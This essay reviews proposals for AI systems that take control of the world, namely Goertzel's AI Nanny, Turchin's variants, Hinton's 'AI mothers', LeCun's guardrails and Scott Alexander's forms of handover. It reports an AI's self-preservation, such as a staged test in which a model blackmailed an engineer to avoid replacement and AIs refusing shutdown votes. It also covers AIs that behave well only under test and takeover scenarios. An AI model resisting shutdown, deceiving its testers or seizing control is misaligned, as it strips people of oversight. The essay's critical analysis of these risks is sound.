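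Two recent works support the premise about weak governance. carneross (2026), in *How Power Works*, argues that neither states nor companies can regulate AI, because copies of it run everywhere and its own developers may not understand it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes the accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. The accord came just after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of two US government bodies. Turchin and his co-authors thought that a spectacular AI accident might persuade countries to give up sovereignty to create a Nanny. The OpenAI incident was much milder than the accidents they imagined, but the response was far from a world government.

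Goertzel wanted the Nanny because he thought people would not otherwise have enough time to understand a singularity before it came. This worry looks stronger now. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects runaway AI progress to begin in 2027. But a short timetable also makes the proposal harder to carry out, because somebody would have to build a mildly superhuman AI, stop there, and put it in charge of the planet before anyone else built a stronger one. A reader of the 2011 essay raised this objection at the time, predicting that several competing AGIs would appear at about the same moment and that the Nanny might not be the most powerful.

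The last premise is a value judgement, and Goertzel's own figure of two hundred years fits it badly, because most people would consider that a very long time to limit new technology.

### Whether a Nanny is easier to build

In the best-known criticism, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed the claim that a Nanny would be comparatively easy to make. They argued that making a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a safe superintelligence. Goertzel had already rejected a stronger claim, that a Nanny would be harder to make than a self-improving AI that stays friendly. He found this wholly implausible because only the self-improving AI would have to keep its goals while repeatedly rewriting itself.

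He is right that the Nanny avoids this problem, but its makers must still state goals that cannot go badly wrong when a machine that controls the world's robots pursues them for two centuries. They must also get the machine to adopt those goals rather than slightly different ones. Goertzel thought this manageable for systems such as his own OpenCog, whose designers write explicit goals into the program. He admitted that it might be much harder with an AGI that its designers barely understood, such as a close copy of the brain. Today's leading systems are neural networks that acquire their behaviour in training, so they are closer to the case that worried him.

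Turchin and his colleagues say that an AI Nanny as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes would raise the same control problems as any other strong AI. They allow that a weaker system might work, if someone can find a level of intelligence at which it can control the world's research and people can still control it.

Sotala and Yampolskiy cited Goertzel's 2012 paper but did not list the Nanny among the proposals they found most promising. For the medium term they preferred regulation, merging people with machines, confining AGI, AI that only answers questions, and AI with deliberately weak motivations. For the long term they favoured AI that learns human values and AI with a human-like architecture. Several of these have serious problems, so the Nanny's omission is at most mild evidence against it.

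### Turchin's narrower Nannies

Alexey Turchin, who writes on catastrophic risk, accepted the criticism and tried to design a Nanny that avoids it. He reasoned that humanity must not create AGI, because nobody can show that it is safe, but needs something like AGI to stop others from creating it and to guard against other catastrophes. He therefore looked for machines that have some of the properties of an AGI but not others.

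In *Narrow AI Nanny: Reaching Strategic Advantage via Narrow AI*, Turchin proposes a Nanny without general intelligence. It would be a set of specialised programs, powered by huge amounts of data, that run a global surveillance state as a sort of AI police. First, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most likely the US National Security Agency or the Chinese government's, would use specialised AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other country, for instance by learning where all the enemy's nuclear weapons are and how to disable them. It would then force the other countries to accept inspections, and would monitor anyone who might build an unauthorised AGI. Turchin expected such an advantage to last a year at most, so the service would have to move fast.

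He called this plan dangerous but realistic, and listed corruption and a "mafia-state" among the ways it could fail. The plan largely meets Muehlhauser and Salamon's point, since a surveillance program with no general goals needs much less alignment than a superintelligence. But Goertzel's machine was a caretaker because it was inclined to respect majorities, listen to critics and leave after 200 years. Under this plan the people who run the programs hold the power, and nothing inclines them to do the same.

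*First human upload as AI Nanny*, also by Turchin, proposes giving the role to an upload, a copy of a person's mind that runs as software. The nanny would still have general intelligence, and on fast hardware it could think much faster than anyone alive while keeping human values. Turchin and his co-authors call such a ruler an "AI king". He expects it to be less risky because it would be less different from its subjects. Since uploading technology lags behind AI, he suggests using a working model of a human mind instead, or a group of people helped by specialised AI.

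When critics said that a powerful machine would turn into a dictator, Goertzel replied, much as Yudkowsky had, that power corrupts people because of their psychology, which a machine need not share. This defence does not work for Turchin's king, because an uploaded human mind has human psychology. The upload would be easier to understand than Goertzel's Nanny, but power would be more likely to corrupt it.

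### Surveillance and tyranny

Goertzel answered the objection that surveillance on this scale is impossible by citing *The Transparent Society*, in which David Brin argues that everybody will soon be able to see what everybody else is doing. This supports only the claim that the technology is coming. Brin also describes a different society, since people who can all watch one another have some protection against abuse. The Nanny would watch everyone, and nobody could watch it with the same power. Turchin and his colleagues cite a practical warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that proposals for draconian surveillance make efforts toward beneficial AI look like the problem.

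Launching an AI Nanny might be more dangerous than living under one. If an AI built in one country tried to stop AI projects in another, the second country could regard that as an act of war. Turchin and his co-authors add that rivals might launch a nuclear strike to prevent such an AI from running, and that even intending to build one would be provocative.

Critics also asked Goertzel why anyone should trust the builders not to add a secret override that makes the Nanny obey them alone. He answered that the builders would have a reason not to, because rivals who suspected an override would probably capture them and torture them for the password. But tyrants throughout history have taken similar risks. His other answer, that an open, international and democratic project would make an override less likely, is much better. Such a project would be hard to complete quickly, though, and requiring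 one rules out the unilateral launch that he considered conceivable.

His comparison with government has a similar weakness. People tolerate an odious government partly because they can remove it or leave, but the Nanny would be a singleton, with the dangers Bostrom saw in a bad one.

### Whether a temporary ruler would leave

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. His specification, however, requires the Nanny to "cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI" within 200 years, so whether humans ever governed themselves would depend on that successor.

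The handover requires a suitable successor, but a more intelligent AI is the kind of technology the Nanny suppresses. The Nanny would therefore have to let people research such an AI and decide when to let them finish. Goertzel thought that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involves an almost irreducible uncertainty. Two centuries of study might reduce that uncertainty somewhat, but the Nanny would still have to approve a mind it could not fully understand.

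The Nanny could delay the singularity for a fixed time, until certain conditions hold, or permanently, according to LessWrong. With a fixed date, the Nanny doesn't have to judge whether people still need it, and anyone can check whether the date has passed. But the date might come too early or too late. Asked what would happen if people solved the problem after 20 years, Goertzel accepted that they would have to wait the other 180 and recommended patience, although the wording "within 200 years" would seem to allow an early exit. If people had not solved it after 200 years, he suggested relaunching the Nanny for a couple of hundred more. Every relaunch would have the same justification as the first launch, so a series of temporary Nannies could easily become permanent.

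If the Nanny's rule ended only when certain conditions were met, its length could depend on circumstances, but somebody would have to judge whether the conditions had been met. The Nanny would have the most information, but it would be judging whether to give up its own power.

Critics also raised a worry based on Steve Omohundro's work on "basic AI drives", which suggests that almost any AI would seek resources and try to preserve itself. Goertzel thought the arguments were mainly evolutionary and applied only to AIs competing with rough equals. Sotala and Yampolskiy instead trace the reasoning to standard microeconomics, in which extra resources and continued existence help an agent pursue nearly any goal, even without competitors. Goertzel still has a partial answer, because leaving on time is one of the Nanny's goals, and an agent with only that goal would need to survive only until the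 deadline. But the Nanny would also have goals without a deadline, such as abolishing disease and death, and if it expected its successor to do worse at these, it would have a reason to stay. The designers could make the handover override every other goal, but then the Nanny would hand over control on schedule even if its successor were bad.

People's dependence on the Nanny might also make its departure harder. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that as AGIs make more decisions, replacing them will become more difficult, even if they stop being subservient. Two hundred years is long enough for a civilisation to forget how to manage without one. If the Nanny abolished involuntary death, that might help a little, since many of the people who launched it would still be alive to remind others when it was due to step down.

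### Goertzel's later position

Goertzel now argues mostly for openness and speed. In May 2026 he debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, who believes that advanced AI may well kill everyone. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira introduces him as believing that AGI is more likely to benefit humanity if its development is open and decentralised than if a few companies, governments or armies control it. Goertzel predicted that AGI would arrive in 2029. He also said that beneficial superintelligence may be the only way to stop humanity from destroying itself, so he still believes in the danger that led him to propose the Nanny, but he no longer proposes to wait 200 years. He would like to believe that a superintelligence will probably become compassionate even if it starts out nasty, but admitted that he had not quite convinced himself.

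Goertzel's view of regulation is clear from the title of Faggella's interview with him, *Ben Goertzel - Regulating AGI May Do More Harm Than Good*. In *Безработица и голод* (2026), an interview with the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, he calls the contest between countries over AI an "oligopoly" of data and computing power. He expects breakthroughs to come from pooling specialists and servers around the world, and his company SingularityNET aims for decentralised, democratic AI.

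In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the leading developers to slow down. Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, agrees that they were proceeding without adequate care, but thinks that sincere worry had become mixed with self-interest and elitism. He doubts that getting AGI into the right hands is the answer, because he thinks evil arises in a system when its drives go out of balance. He applies this to any mind, and says that companies, nations and groups of humans and AIs can all become grandiose.

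That conflicts with what he said in 2011, when he treated corruption by power as a human weakness that a well-designed machine would not share. He could still defend the Nanny by arguing that minds usually lose their balance through competing for limited resources, and a Nanny with no rivals would face little competition. But his older argument also counts against his newer position, because if small groups can do more and more damage with fewer and fewer resources, open and decentralised AGI gives them more of that power. Turchin and his colleagues, who list SingularityNET among the decentralised approaches, say a network of many AIs may be unstable and may eventually produce a single agent that improves faster than the rest and destroys the network.

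## Hinton's proposal for AI mothers

In August 2025, at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton urged companies to build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it would still care about people once it was much cleverer than they are. Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. His proposal includes no end date, unlike Goertzel's for a nanny that would give up its role after 200 years. It also focuses on the AI's motive, and Hinton has said little about what powers the AI would have, which Yudkowsky and Goertzel tried to specify for their machines.

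### From survival to motherhood

Egan reported Hinton's Ai4 talk for CNN in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*. Hinton started from the claim that any smart AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. Goertzel's critics had made the same point to him, drawing on Omohundro's "basic AI drives". Egan mentions an AI model that tried to avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer over an affair it had learned about from an email. This happened in a staged test, so it shows that a present model can act this way, but not that every agent will.

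Hinton then argued that people could not stay in charge of such agents by keeping them submissive, because the agents would get around any restriction. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* quotes him asking the audience to imagine running a playground of three-year-olds while also working for them. An adult in that job could get nearly anything past the children by offering sweets.

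Hinton knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". A mother's instincts make her respond to the baby, and she is also under social pressure to look after it. He concluded that developers should make machines that care about people in this way. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said.

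One example is enough to show that such a relationship is possible, but it gives little guidance on how to create another. Mothers' attachment to their babies evolved over millions of years, and a baby carries its mother's genes. People would have no such connection to a superintelligence. Hinton himself pointed out in 2026 that people give chickens no rights because they think they are cleverer, and this kind of relationship between a more and a less intelligent species is much more common.

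"Controlled" is also too strong a word. A baby's cry can get it fed at three in the morning, but the baby has no say in where the family lives, and the mother decides what the crying means. Hinton's argument supports the idea of a machine that responds to human distress, but not one that people steer.

Care would not remove the drive for control either. A devoted mother wants to stay alive and to have authority over the household because her child needs her. A caring superintelligence might seek as much power as an indifferent one and use it better.

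### Later versions

Hinton has often repeated the proposal since, and has said more about what he wants. In November 2025 he said that people must make AI "care about us more than it cares about itself". At a conference in Toronto in 2026 he went beyond survival, with a slide saying that AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*. He has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, but in Toronto he argued that more powerful AI is inevitable because it is so useful, and described AI mothers as "the best I can do here, so far".

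Hinton has also said that he prefers a mother to an assistant because "an assistant is someone you can fire" and "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in Boran, 2026, *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*).

In October 2026 he made the case again at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that he compared AI to a tiger cub that may grow up to eat its owners. He said that getting rid of AI is not an option because it offers too many benefits, so people should try to make it more like a mother. He also thought there was little time left to intervene, since AI systems may move to internal languages that people cannot understand. Three days later he gave the Gödel Lecture in Vienna, where he again said that AI should relate to people as a mother does to her child.

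The proposal leaves much open in the two test situations. A mother stops her baby from climbing the stairs, so on a literal reading the machine would keep the climber off her mountain. But the Toronto slide suggests a mother who wants her children to do what they are capable of, and she might let the climber go while worrying a great deal. Hinton hasn't said which he means. The answer is clearer for the vote to switch the machine off, because a mother whom nobody can fire would stay. She would be distressed that her children wanted her gone and would probably try to find out what was wrong.

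### Whether the machine would keep its care

A superintelligence might be able to rewrite its own code and delete its concern for people. At Ai4, Hinton replied that most machines that cared about people would not want to, "because they don't want us to die". At Starmus he gave the example of a mother whose baby is crying. She may wish she could sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed, because she knows the baby would suffer.

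This reasoning is sound, but it applies equally to mistaken goals. An agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. A machine that cares about people would want to keep caring, because it would foresee that they would be worse off without its care. A machine with a slightly wrong idea of care would resist correction just as firmly. For example, if it had learned that good care means keeping people calm, it would not want to stop sedating them.

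The reasoning also applies only to a deliberate decision to stop caring. A caring machine that hears complaints from eight billion people might well, and perhaps sensibly, halve its sensitivity to minor ones so that it can attend to serious ones. After ten such changes, its sensitivity to minor complaints would be less than a thousandth of what it was, and it would have judged each change with only the concern that the earlier ones had left. Ordinary learning could weaken its concern in a similar way without any decision.

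Hinton said that most of the machines would keep their maternal instinct. In Toronto he said that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. This would work if the caring machines stayed stronger. But a machine that uses no resources to look after people has more left for growth, so somebody would have to ensure that the caring machines kept their lead.

### Training a machine to care

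Hinton offers no training method, and he said at Ai4 that it was not clear to him how to carry out his proposal technically. When an interviewer asked him in November 2025 whether anyone had begun work on it, he answered "Not really". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers still have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligence would consistently put human safety first.

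Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tries to build a very small version of the proposal. He starts from the idea that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, so he has one neural network, the "mother", bring up another, the "child". In the child's simulated world, a few people sometimes ask for water, and the child must serve each of them within two steps. It could instead use that time to earn a reward from its own task. Some of the water is poisoned, and the child can replace it. Balogh tests whether the child still helps people after the mother has gone and its own task has become far more rewarding.

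Balogh first proves that a learner whose objective and inputs take no account of what happens to other people will learn the same behaviour whether its actions harm them or not. Someone therefore has to supply care from outside. He does this by separating two kinds of learning. The child can learn how to pursue its own goals from any source, but it learns which actions are acceptable only from their effects on the recipient, according to a list of harms that it cannot change. Before each action, a veto removes the unacceptable options, and the child chooses the one it likes best from those that remain.

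In one test, Balogh raised the child's reward for its own task to 60, compared with 3 for giving someone clean water. No child with the veto poisoned anyone in the five runs. Without the veto, children in three runs were still poisoning people at the end of an earlier phase, although they had learned correctly which actions were harmful. But one of the five runs with the veto got stuck and kept causing avoidable harm. Overall, the test failed the criteria Balogh had set in advance, two of which he now considers badly designed. In a later experiment with stricter protections, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

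These results are encouraging, but they come from a world with only 27 kinds of situation, whose rules the designer knew completely. Balogh says it is still unknown whether a large model forms the kind of internal description of people's needs that his guarantee requires. The results also don't support Hinton's answer about self-modification, which is to hope for a machine that could remove its care but doesn't want to. Balogh's child keeps its care because it cannot alter the veto, and he has no general result on whether it would choose to keep it.

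Some evidence suggests that dispositions can pass from one large model to another. Balogh cites experiments by Cloud and colleagues in which a model trained on another model's outputs picked up that model's traits, even when the outputs were only sequences of numbers. This happened only when the two models had a common origin or already behaved alike. The process might help an AI mother pass on her care, but it has also passed on misaligned behaviour.

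Testing the result would be hard too. At Starmus, Hinton described a "Volkswagen effect", named after the company that cheated in emissions tests, in which an AI that notices it is being tested may behave well only until the test is over. He raised this as a danger of AI in general, but it is a particular problem for his own proposal, because a machine that only pretended to care would also pass a test of caring. The experiment by Del Pinal and his colleagues raises a different worry, because their models became more willing to resist human control as their training in virtue increased.

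### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of LeCun's own idea. LeCun had presented that idea at Harvard more than a year before Ai4 (LeCun, 2024, *Objective-Driven AI*). In his version, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, developers would build the system so that it can act only to achieve its objectives, within fixed guardrails. Two of the guardrails would be subservience to humans and empathy. Many others would be simple rules, such as not running people over, or not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

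The two proposals differ more than LeCun suggests, because Hinton thinks subservience will fail. In Bostrom's terms, LeCun's machine is closer to a genie, and it would presumably let the climber go and accept the vote to switch it off. Hinton could reply that nobody can write a rule for every dangerous thing a superintelligence might think of, and that a rule about kitchen knives doesn't help against a plan no human would have imagined. This is a serious problem for the simple rules and less of one for empathy, but LeCun would still need to explain how to build empathy into a machine, which Hinton hasn't solved either.

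Balogh's results support LeCun on one point. When care was only a multiplier on the child's own reward, a large enough reward could outweigh it. A fixed penalty for harm worked only if there was a limit on how much the child could value its own goals. A veto, which is a kind of guardrail, did not have this weakness. So even someone who wants a caring machine has a reason to make its care a limit on what it may do, not just one strong desire among others.

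LeCun also observed that people's parental instincts extend to helpless or cute animals of other species, including some they would otherwise eat. He meant this as encouragement, and it shows that care can extend beyond its original object, as Hinton's proposal requires, although most people who find lambs endearing still eat them.

### Whether computers can have a mother's care

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran endorses this argument and says that a machine could at best simulate caring, with no guarantee that it would continue to do so once incentives change.

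The best reply is that Hinton's proposal requires a machine to behave like a mother, not to have a mother's hormones. An opinion piece on illuminem describes how prolactin and oxytocin activate reward pathways in the brain, so that an adult mammal that used to avoid infants becomes strongly motivated to look after them. Training also changes what a machine tends to do, and it might produce an equally strong motive without hormones. The machine doesn't have to feel anything either. Hinton thinks that some present systems may already have subjective experiences, which the researchers Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi deny, but a machine that reliably pulled children out of rivers would save them whether or not it had such experiences.

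Thagard's objection is more convincing as a point about permanence. Biology may not be necessary for care, but it makes care much harder to remove. A human mother cannot easily edit her own brain chemistry, and nobody else can copy her and retrain the copy. People can edit, copy and retrain software, and a superintelligence might do the same to itself.

### Whether the picture depends on a narrow view of gender

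Boran calls the proposal sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because she thinks it assumes that care is feminine and that women naturally sacrifice themselves. Harrison Dupré, in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that maternal instinct exists as Hinton describes it. Many mothers do not bond with their babies immediately, and research has repeatedly found that they often learn attachment over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea of innate female tenderness over decades and presented it as science.

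Hinton can drop the word "maternal" without losing his argument, since fathers and grandparents also get up for crying babies. Some years before Ai4, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that AI researchers should learn from everyone who raises children, including babysitters and preschool teachers. The evidence that people learn to care would even fit Balogh's view that a machine would have to learn it too.

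But if human care depends on time, practice and other people's expectations, the example gives less reason to think that developers can install it as an instinct. Hinton himself mentioned the social pressure on mothers. A mother who neglects her child has to face relatives, neighbours and perhaps a court, and it is hard to see who could put similar pressure on a superintelligence. Boran's other complaint is therefore more important. She says the real divide is one of power, because a few companies build AI to serve their own interests, and she wants governance and accountability instead of a metaphor. Nobody would be able to hold Hinton's machine accountable the way parents hold a babysitter accountable.

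### Children who never leave home

Mothers raise their children to become independent. Drawing on Gopnik, Rousse argues in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) that a good caregiver supports the other person's developing agency rather than aiming at a fixed outcome. A human baby grows up to be roughly its mother's equal and may end up looking after her. Humanity would never catch up with a superintelligence, so Hinton's AI mother would have no natural point at which to stop looking after people.

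Other speakers at Ai4 wanted people to have a different relationship with AI. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who runs World Labs, called Hinton's framing wrong and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Li was talking about AI as a powerful tool, while Hinton expects an agent with wants of its own, so they disagree mainly about what AI will be. Shear accepts that AI systems will keep trying to avoid shutdown, but collaboration usually requires each side to have something the other needs, and it isn't obvious what people could offer a superintelligence.

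Hinton's best answer is probably in the Toronto slide. Parents of an adult with a severe learning disability may look after her all her life, and good parents still let her decide whatever she can. They might help her live in her own flat, and accept some of her choices even when they dislike them. A machine that wanted people to realise their full potential could behave the same way. It would also need what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls respect, as distinct from care, because it would have to accept some decisions it thought bad for people. But in Hinton's version the mother alone would judge how limited her children's potential was, and the children could not move out or ask a court to review her judgement.

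## The 2026 debate over handing control to an aligned AI

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander argued in *Against Against Handover*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that people might sensibly choose to put AI in charge. The essay defends *handoverism*, the view that people should put their own interests first and that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests well. Unlike Hinton, Alexander spells out what the AI would control. He describes five arrangements in order of strength, from an army of machines that refuses to join a coup to a godlike AI that arranges the world as it sees fit.

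He separates handoverism from *successionism*, the belief that AIs should replace humans as rulers of Earth, even if they kill people or trample on their interests. He was answering three critical essays that he thought confused the two ideas, though he later thanked commenters for pointing out that the essays do make the distinction. The two views have clearly different motives, but a successionist and a handoverist could build the same machine, give it the same powers, and differ only in how they would feel if it neglected people.

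The view seems fairly common among people who work on AI. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo (2026) wrote in *Handing over humanity* that many people there see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Teslo's estimate that some version of the view is held by 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the big laboratories, and by a higher share of people in core roles inside them. The estimate is a newcomer's impression, not a survey result.

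### Five forms of handover

Alexander begins with the danger from people. He says that officials who would like to be tyrants fail in a democracy because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to hold power, and both groups believe in democracy. Once AI can do both jobs, a handful of people who command the machines could take over, and with advanced enough technology they might control everyone else's minds forever. The defenders of freedom would have to defeat every attempt. If the chance of a successful coup were 1% a year, for example, a democracy would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries.

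His weakest form of handover, Kemalist AI, is meant to prevent this. The military AIs would be loyal to democracy and would refuse anyone's order to overthrow it. People would keep control of everything else, including elections and law-making. Alexander thinks this differs little from the present, since people already depend on soldiers who believe in democracy, but he admits the new arrangement would be "more final".

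Human soldiers also have separate consciences, so a general who orders a coup cannot be sure which regiments will obey. Ten thousand copies of one AI would probably all make the same choice, so a single flaw in their idea of democracy would affect the whole army. The name is also a warning, because it recalls Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, whose army saw itself as the guardian of his secular republic and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 to protect it.

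In the next form, President Claude, an AI may also run for office. Alexander imagines future elections in which psychopaths use AI-made propaganda to frighten people into voting for them, and asks why honest machines should guard a state run by such people. He also imagines a presidential election between four well-known American politicians and a perfectly aligned "Claude 10", named after Anthropic's AI model. It cannot lie, wants only to serve, consults wiser people where it falls short, and is closer to the reader's politics than any of its rivals. He asks whether the reader would vote for it. The AI would have a president's powers, and elections would continue.

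Most people who accept the whole description would probably vote for the AI as president, but voters would have only a campaign to judge by. By Alexander's own account, propaganda would by then be good enough to make a psychopath look like a public servant. A skilled liar would also claim to be incapable of lying. Another question is who could retrain the AI, since the company that made it would know how.

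The Parliament of Angels would replace politicians with AIs that represent individual voters. Alexander thinks representatives may be corrupt or out of touch, while voters who decide directly lack the time to do it well. He says interest groups in California, where citizens vote on proposed laws, try tricks like an End Homelessness Act that spends one cent on homelessness and hides, at the bottom, $10 billion for the group itself. Each person would train an AI on their political views by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a favourite pundit and the few points on which they disagree. The AI would then negotiate with everyone else's AIs for thousands of hours and vote as its owner would if they were smarter and better informed. The owner could overrule it at any time.

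This is something like CEV with a veto. Under CEV, the wishes of a less hateful version of Cora overrode her own. Here she could overrule her angel and vote to drain the marsh. But the veto would be hard to use, because the angels make bargains with one another. Suppose Cora's angel has promised to leave the marsh alone in return for a clinic. If she overrules it, the other angels may withdraw the clinic, and she would need to follow thousands of hours of negotiation to know what she would lose by using her veto.

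The Night Watchman is named after the night-watchman state in political theory, which protects people against violence, theft and fraud and leaves the rest to them. A superintelligence in this role would have overwhelming force but use it for only a few purposes. It would keep the peace and let people run their own affairs.

The strongest form is called God. If people build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's, and suggests prompting it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". People would keep whatever it decided they should have. Teslo and Parekh both take this to be the form Alexander favours most. His words "I'd rather" support that reading, but his preference depends on the AI being fully aligned and on people having established that it is.

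The two test situations separate these forms quite sharply. The answers below are inferences from the powers that each form gives the AI.

| Form | The climber | The vote to switch the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Elected politicians decide, as they do now | The AI has to judge whether the vote is an act of democracy or a threat to it |
| President Claude | The president might propose a ban, but lawmakers would have to pass it | Voters elect somebody else |
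| Parliament of Angels | Her angel opposes a ban, and the majority decides | The angels may vote to stay unless enough owners overrule them |
| Night Watchman | It lets her go, since she threatens nobody | It probably refuses |
| God | It decides | It decides |

A weaker form of AI power can be harder to remove than a stronger one. An AI president with a fixed term is easier to remove than an AI army that believes it is defending the constitution. If the country has both, the president's departure depends on whether the army considers the election valid. In Alexander's account, the Kemalist army comes before President Claude, so the first and supposedly mildest step may also be the hardest to reverse.

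### Whether government is a service

Alexander mainly argues that people who dislike the idea of AI rule are thinking like nationalists. On the nationalist view, the state expresses the life of a people, and its leader should be one of their own so that they can feel they are on top. Alexander holds the liberal view that the state is a service provider, which helps individuals achieve their goals by supplying coordination, public order, redistribution and other services. He notes that a president is supposed to be a public servant. He argues that people will let robots collect the rubbish if they are safer and cleaner than human collectors, and he sees no reason to treat robot legislators differently if they supply order and coordination better than human ones.

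He supports this with the example of a white American who voted for Barack Obama in 2008. That voter presumably wanted competence, ethics, courage and good judgement rather than a president who resembled him. By assumption, Claude 10 has more of these qualities than the alternatives.

The argument works well against the view that a ruler must be human simply because the ruled are human. It is a weaker defence of the stronger forms of handover, because a service has a customer. Rubbish collectors answer to a council, which can hire another firm if the work is poor, and the council keeps that power if robots replace the collectors. By the same reasoning, people might replace their legislators with machines and keep the power to dismiss the machines, just as Obama's voters could have removed him in 2012. That gives some support to President Claude and the Parliament of Angels. The godlike AI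 would take over the customer's role as well, and the comparison with rubbish collection does not show that this is acceptable.

Rubbish collection is also unusual because nearly everyone agrees what a clean street looks like. Governments spend much of their time on questions where people's goals conflict, such as how much a childless worker should pay for other people's schools. A provider that settles such questions chooses between its customers and forces the losers to comply. Alexander could correctly reply that human governments already do this, often badly. A liberal can still care who settles these questions without caring about the settler's ethnic group or species. Philosophers who object to domination have one reason to care. Joseph Raz's account of authority is more favourable to Alexander's position, because it allows a ruler to be legitimate if following it helps people act on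 the reasons they already have.

Some people also value doing things themselves. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) says that Alexander's prompt for a godlike AI gave him the same feeling as several smaller episodes. In one, a friend asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game the friend had never run, and had a new world record a couple of days later. This is a problem only if a speedrun is more than a way of getting a fast time.

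### The night watchman and the problem of lock-in

The Night Watchman looks like the best compromise among the five, because it deals with the worst dangers and leaves people to govern themselves. A forum post had already proposed a superintelligence of this kind in 2025. The Night Watchman's role is close to that of Yudkowsky's Sysop and much narrower than that of Goertzel's Nanny.

The objection is that a night watchman is itself a lock-in, meaning an arrangement that later generations cannot change. To keep the peace, it has to stop anyone from building a rival strong enough to defeat it, so it has to outlast every attempt to replace it, even by people with good reasons. It also needs rules on whether a blockade counts as violence, whether a person may create a mind in order to torture it, and who owns a planet that two expeditions reach in the same week. Whoever writes those rules settles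 many political questions for as long as the watchman lasts.

A watchman can easily protect an injustice. One installed in the United States in 1850 to protect property as the law then defined it would have returned escaped slaves to their owners. One told only to prevent violence would have been better for the runaways, but it would also have stopped the Civil War. People in 1850 who sincerely wanted a minimal and neutral guardian would have disagreed about which of these was neutral.

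A supporter could propose letting people amend the rules. If a change needed nearly everyone's agreement, those who benefited from the old rule could block it, as slaveholders would have blocked abolition. If a bare majority were enough, the watchman would be the invincible police force of whichever majority was in power, and minorities would have no escape. A threshold somewhere in between is probably best, but it would not be neutral either. Giving the watchman a fixed term avoids the problem only if people still trust one another when the term ends, since they would then have to keep the peace themselves.

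The better defence compares the watchman with the likely alternative. If Alexander is right about AI armies, that alternative is a dictator whom nobody can overthrow, which would be a much worse lock-in. A watchman that leaves most decisions open would still preserve more of the future than any other permanent power. This argument is persuasive if some permanent power is coming anyway, but it gives little reason to create one if the world could go on as it is, with many states that compete and sometimes fail.

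### Who would decide, and when

Every form of handover depends on someone correctly judging that the AI is aligned, and the stronger forms allow no second attempt. Alexander's condition for the godlike AI is that people "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could determine this. Hinton's worry about AIs that cheat on tests applies here, because an AI that wanted power would have a strong reason to convince its examiners that it was aligned.

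Alexander's preference for the strongest form makes sense if the AI is perfect, because a perfect ruler would want to break a rule only when breaking it was better. But the AI might be right in only 99 of every 100 cases in which it wants to break the rule. The rule is still worth keeping if the one mistake does more than 99 times as much harm as a typical good exception does good, which could easily happen when the whole future is at stake. So someone who is 99% sure of the AI should still want limits on it, and dropping them would require more confidence than anyone has had in a complicated machine.

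The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026. Its leading proposal, Plan A, would delay superintelligence and then hand control to AI. Teslo considers *AI 2040* the most concrete account of a handover. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz counts Plan A among the plans that involve working for a global pause in AI development.

Some invented figures show why the order matters. Suppose a handover today would have a 20% chance of going irreversibly wrong, and each year without one carries a 1% chance of an equally bad, irreversible dictatorship. After about 22 years of waiting, the accumulated risk of dictatorship would also reach 20%, so on these numbers it would be a poor policy to refuse for ever. Handing over at once would also be a poor policy if one year of research could cut the 20% by more than about 0.8 percentage points. It would then be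 better to wait that year and reconsider. A three-year pause that brought the risk down to 15% would raise the overall chance of a good outcome from 80% to about 82%. Anyone who thinks politics can reduce the risk of dictatorship, perhaps by banning AI armies, should be willing to wait much longer.

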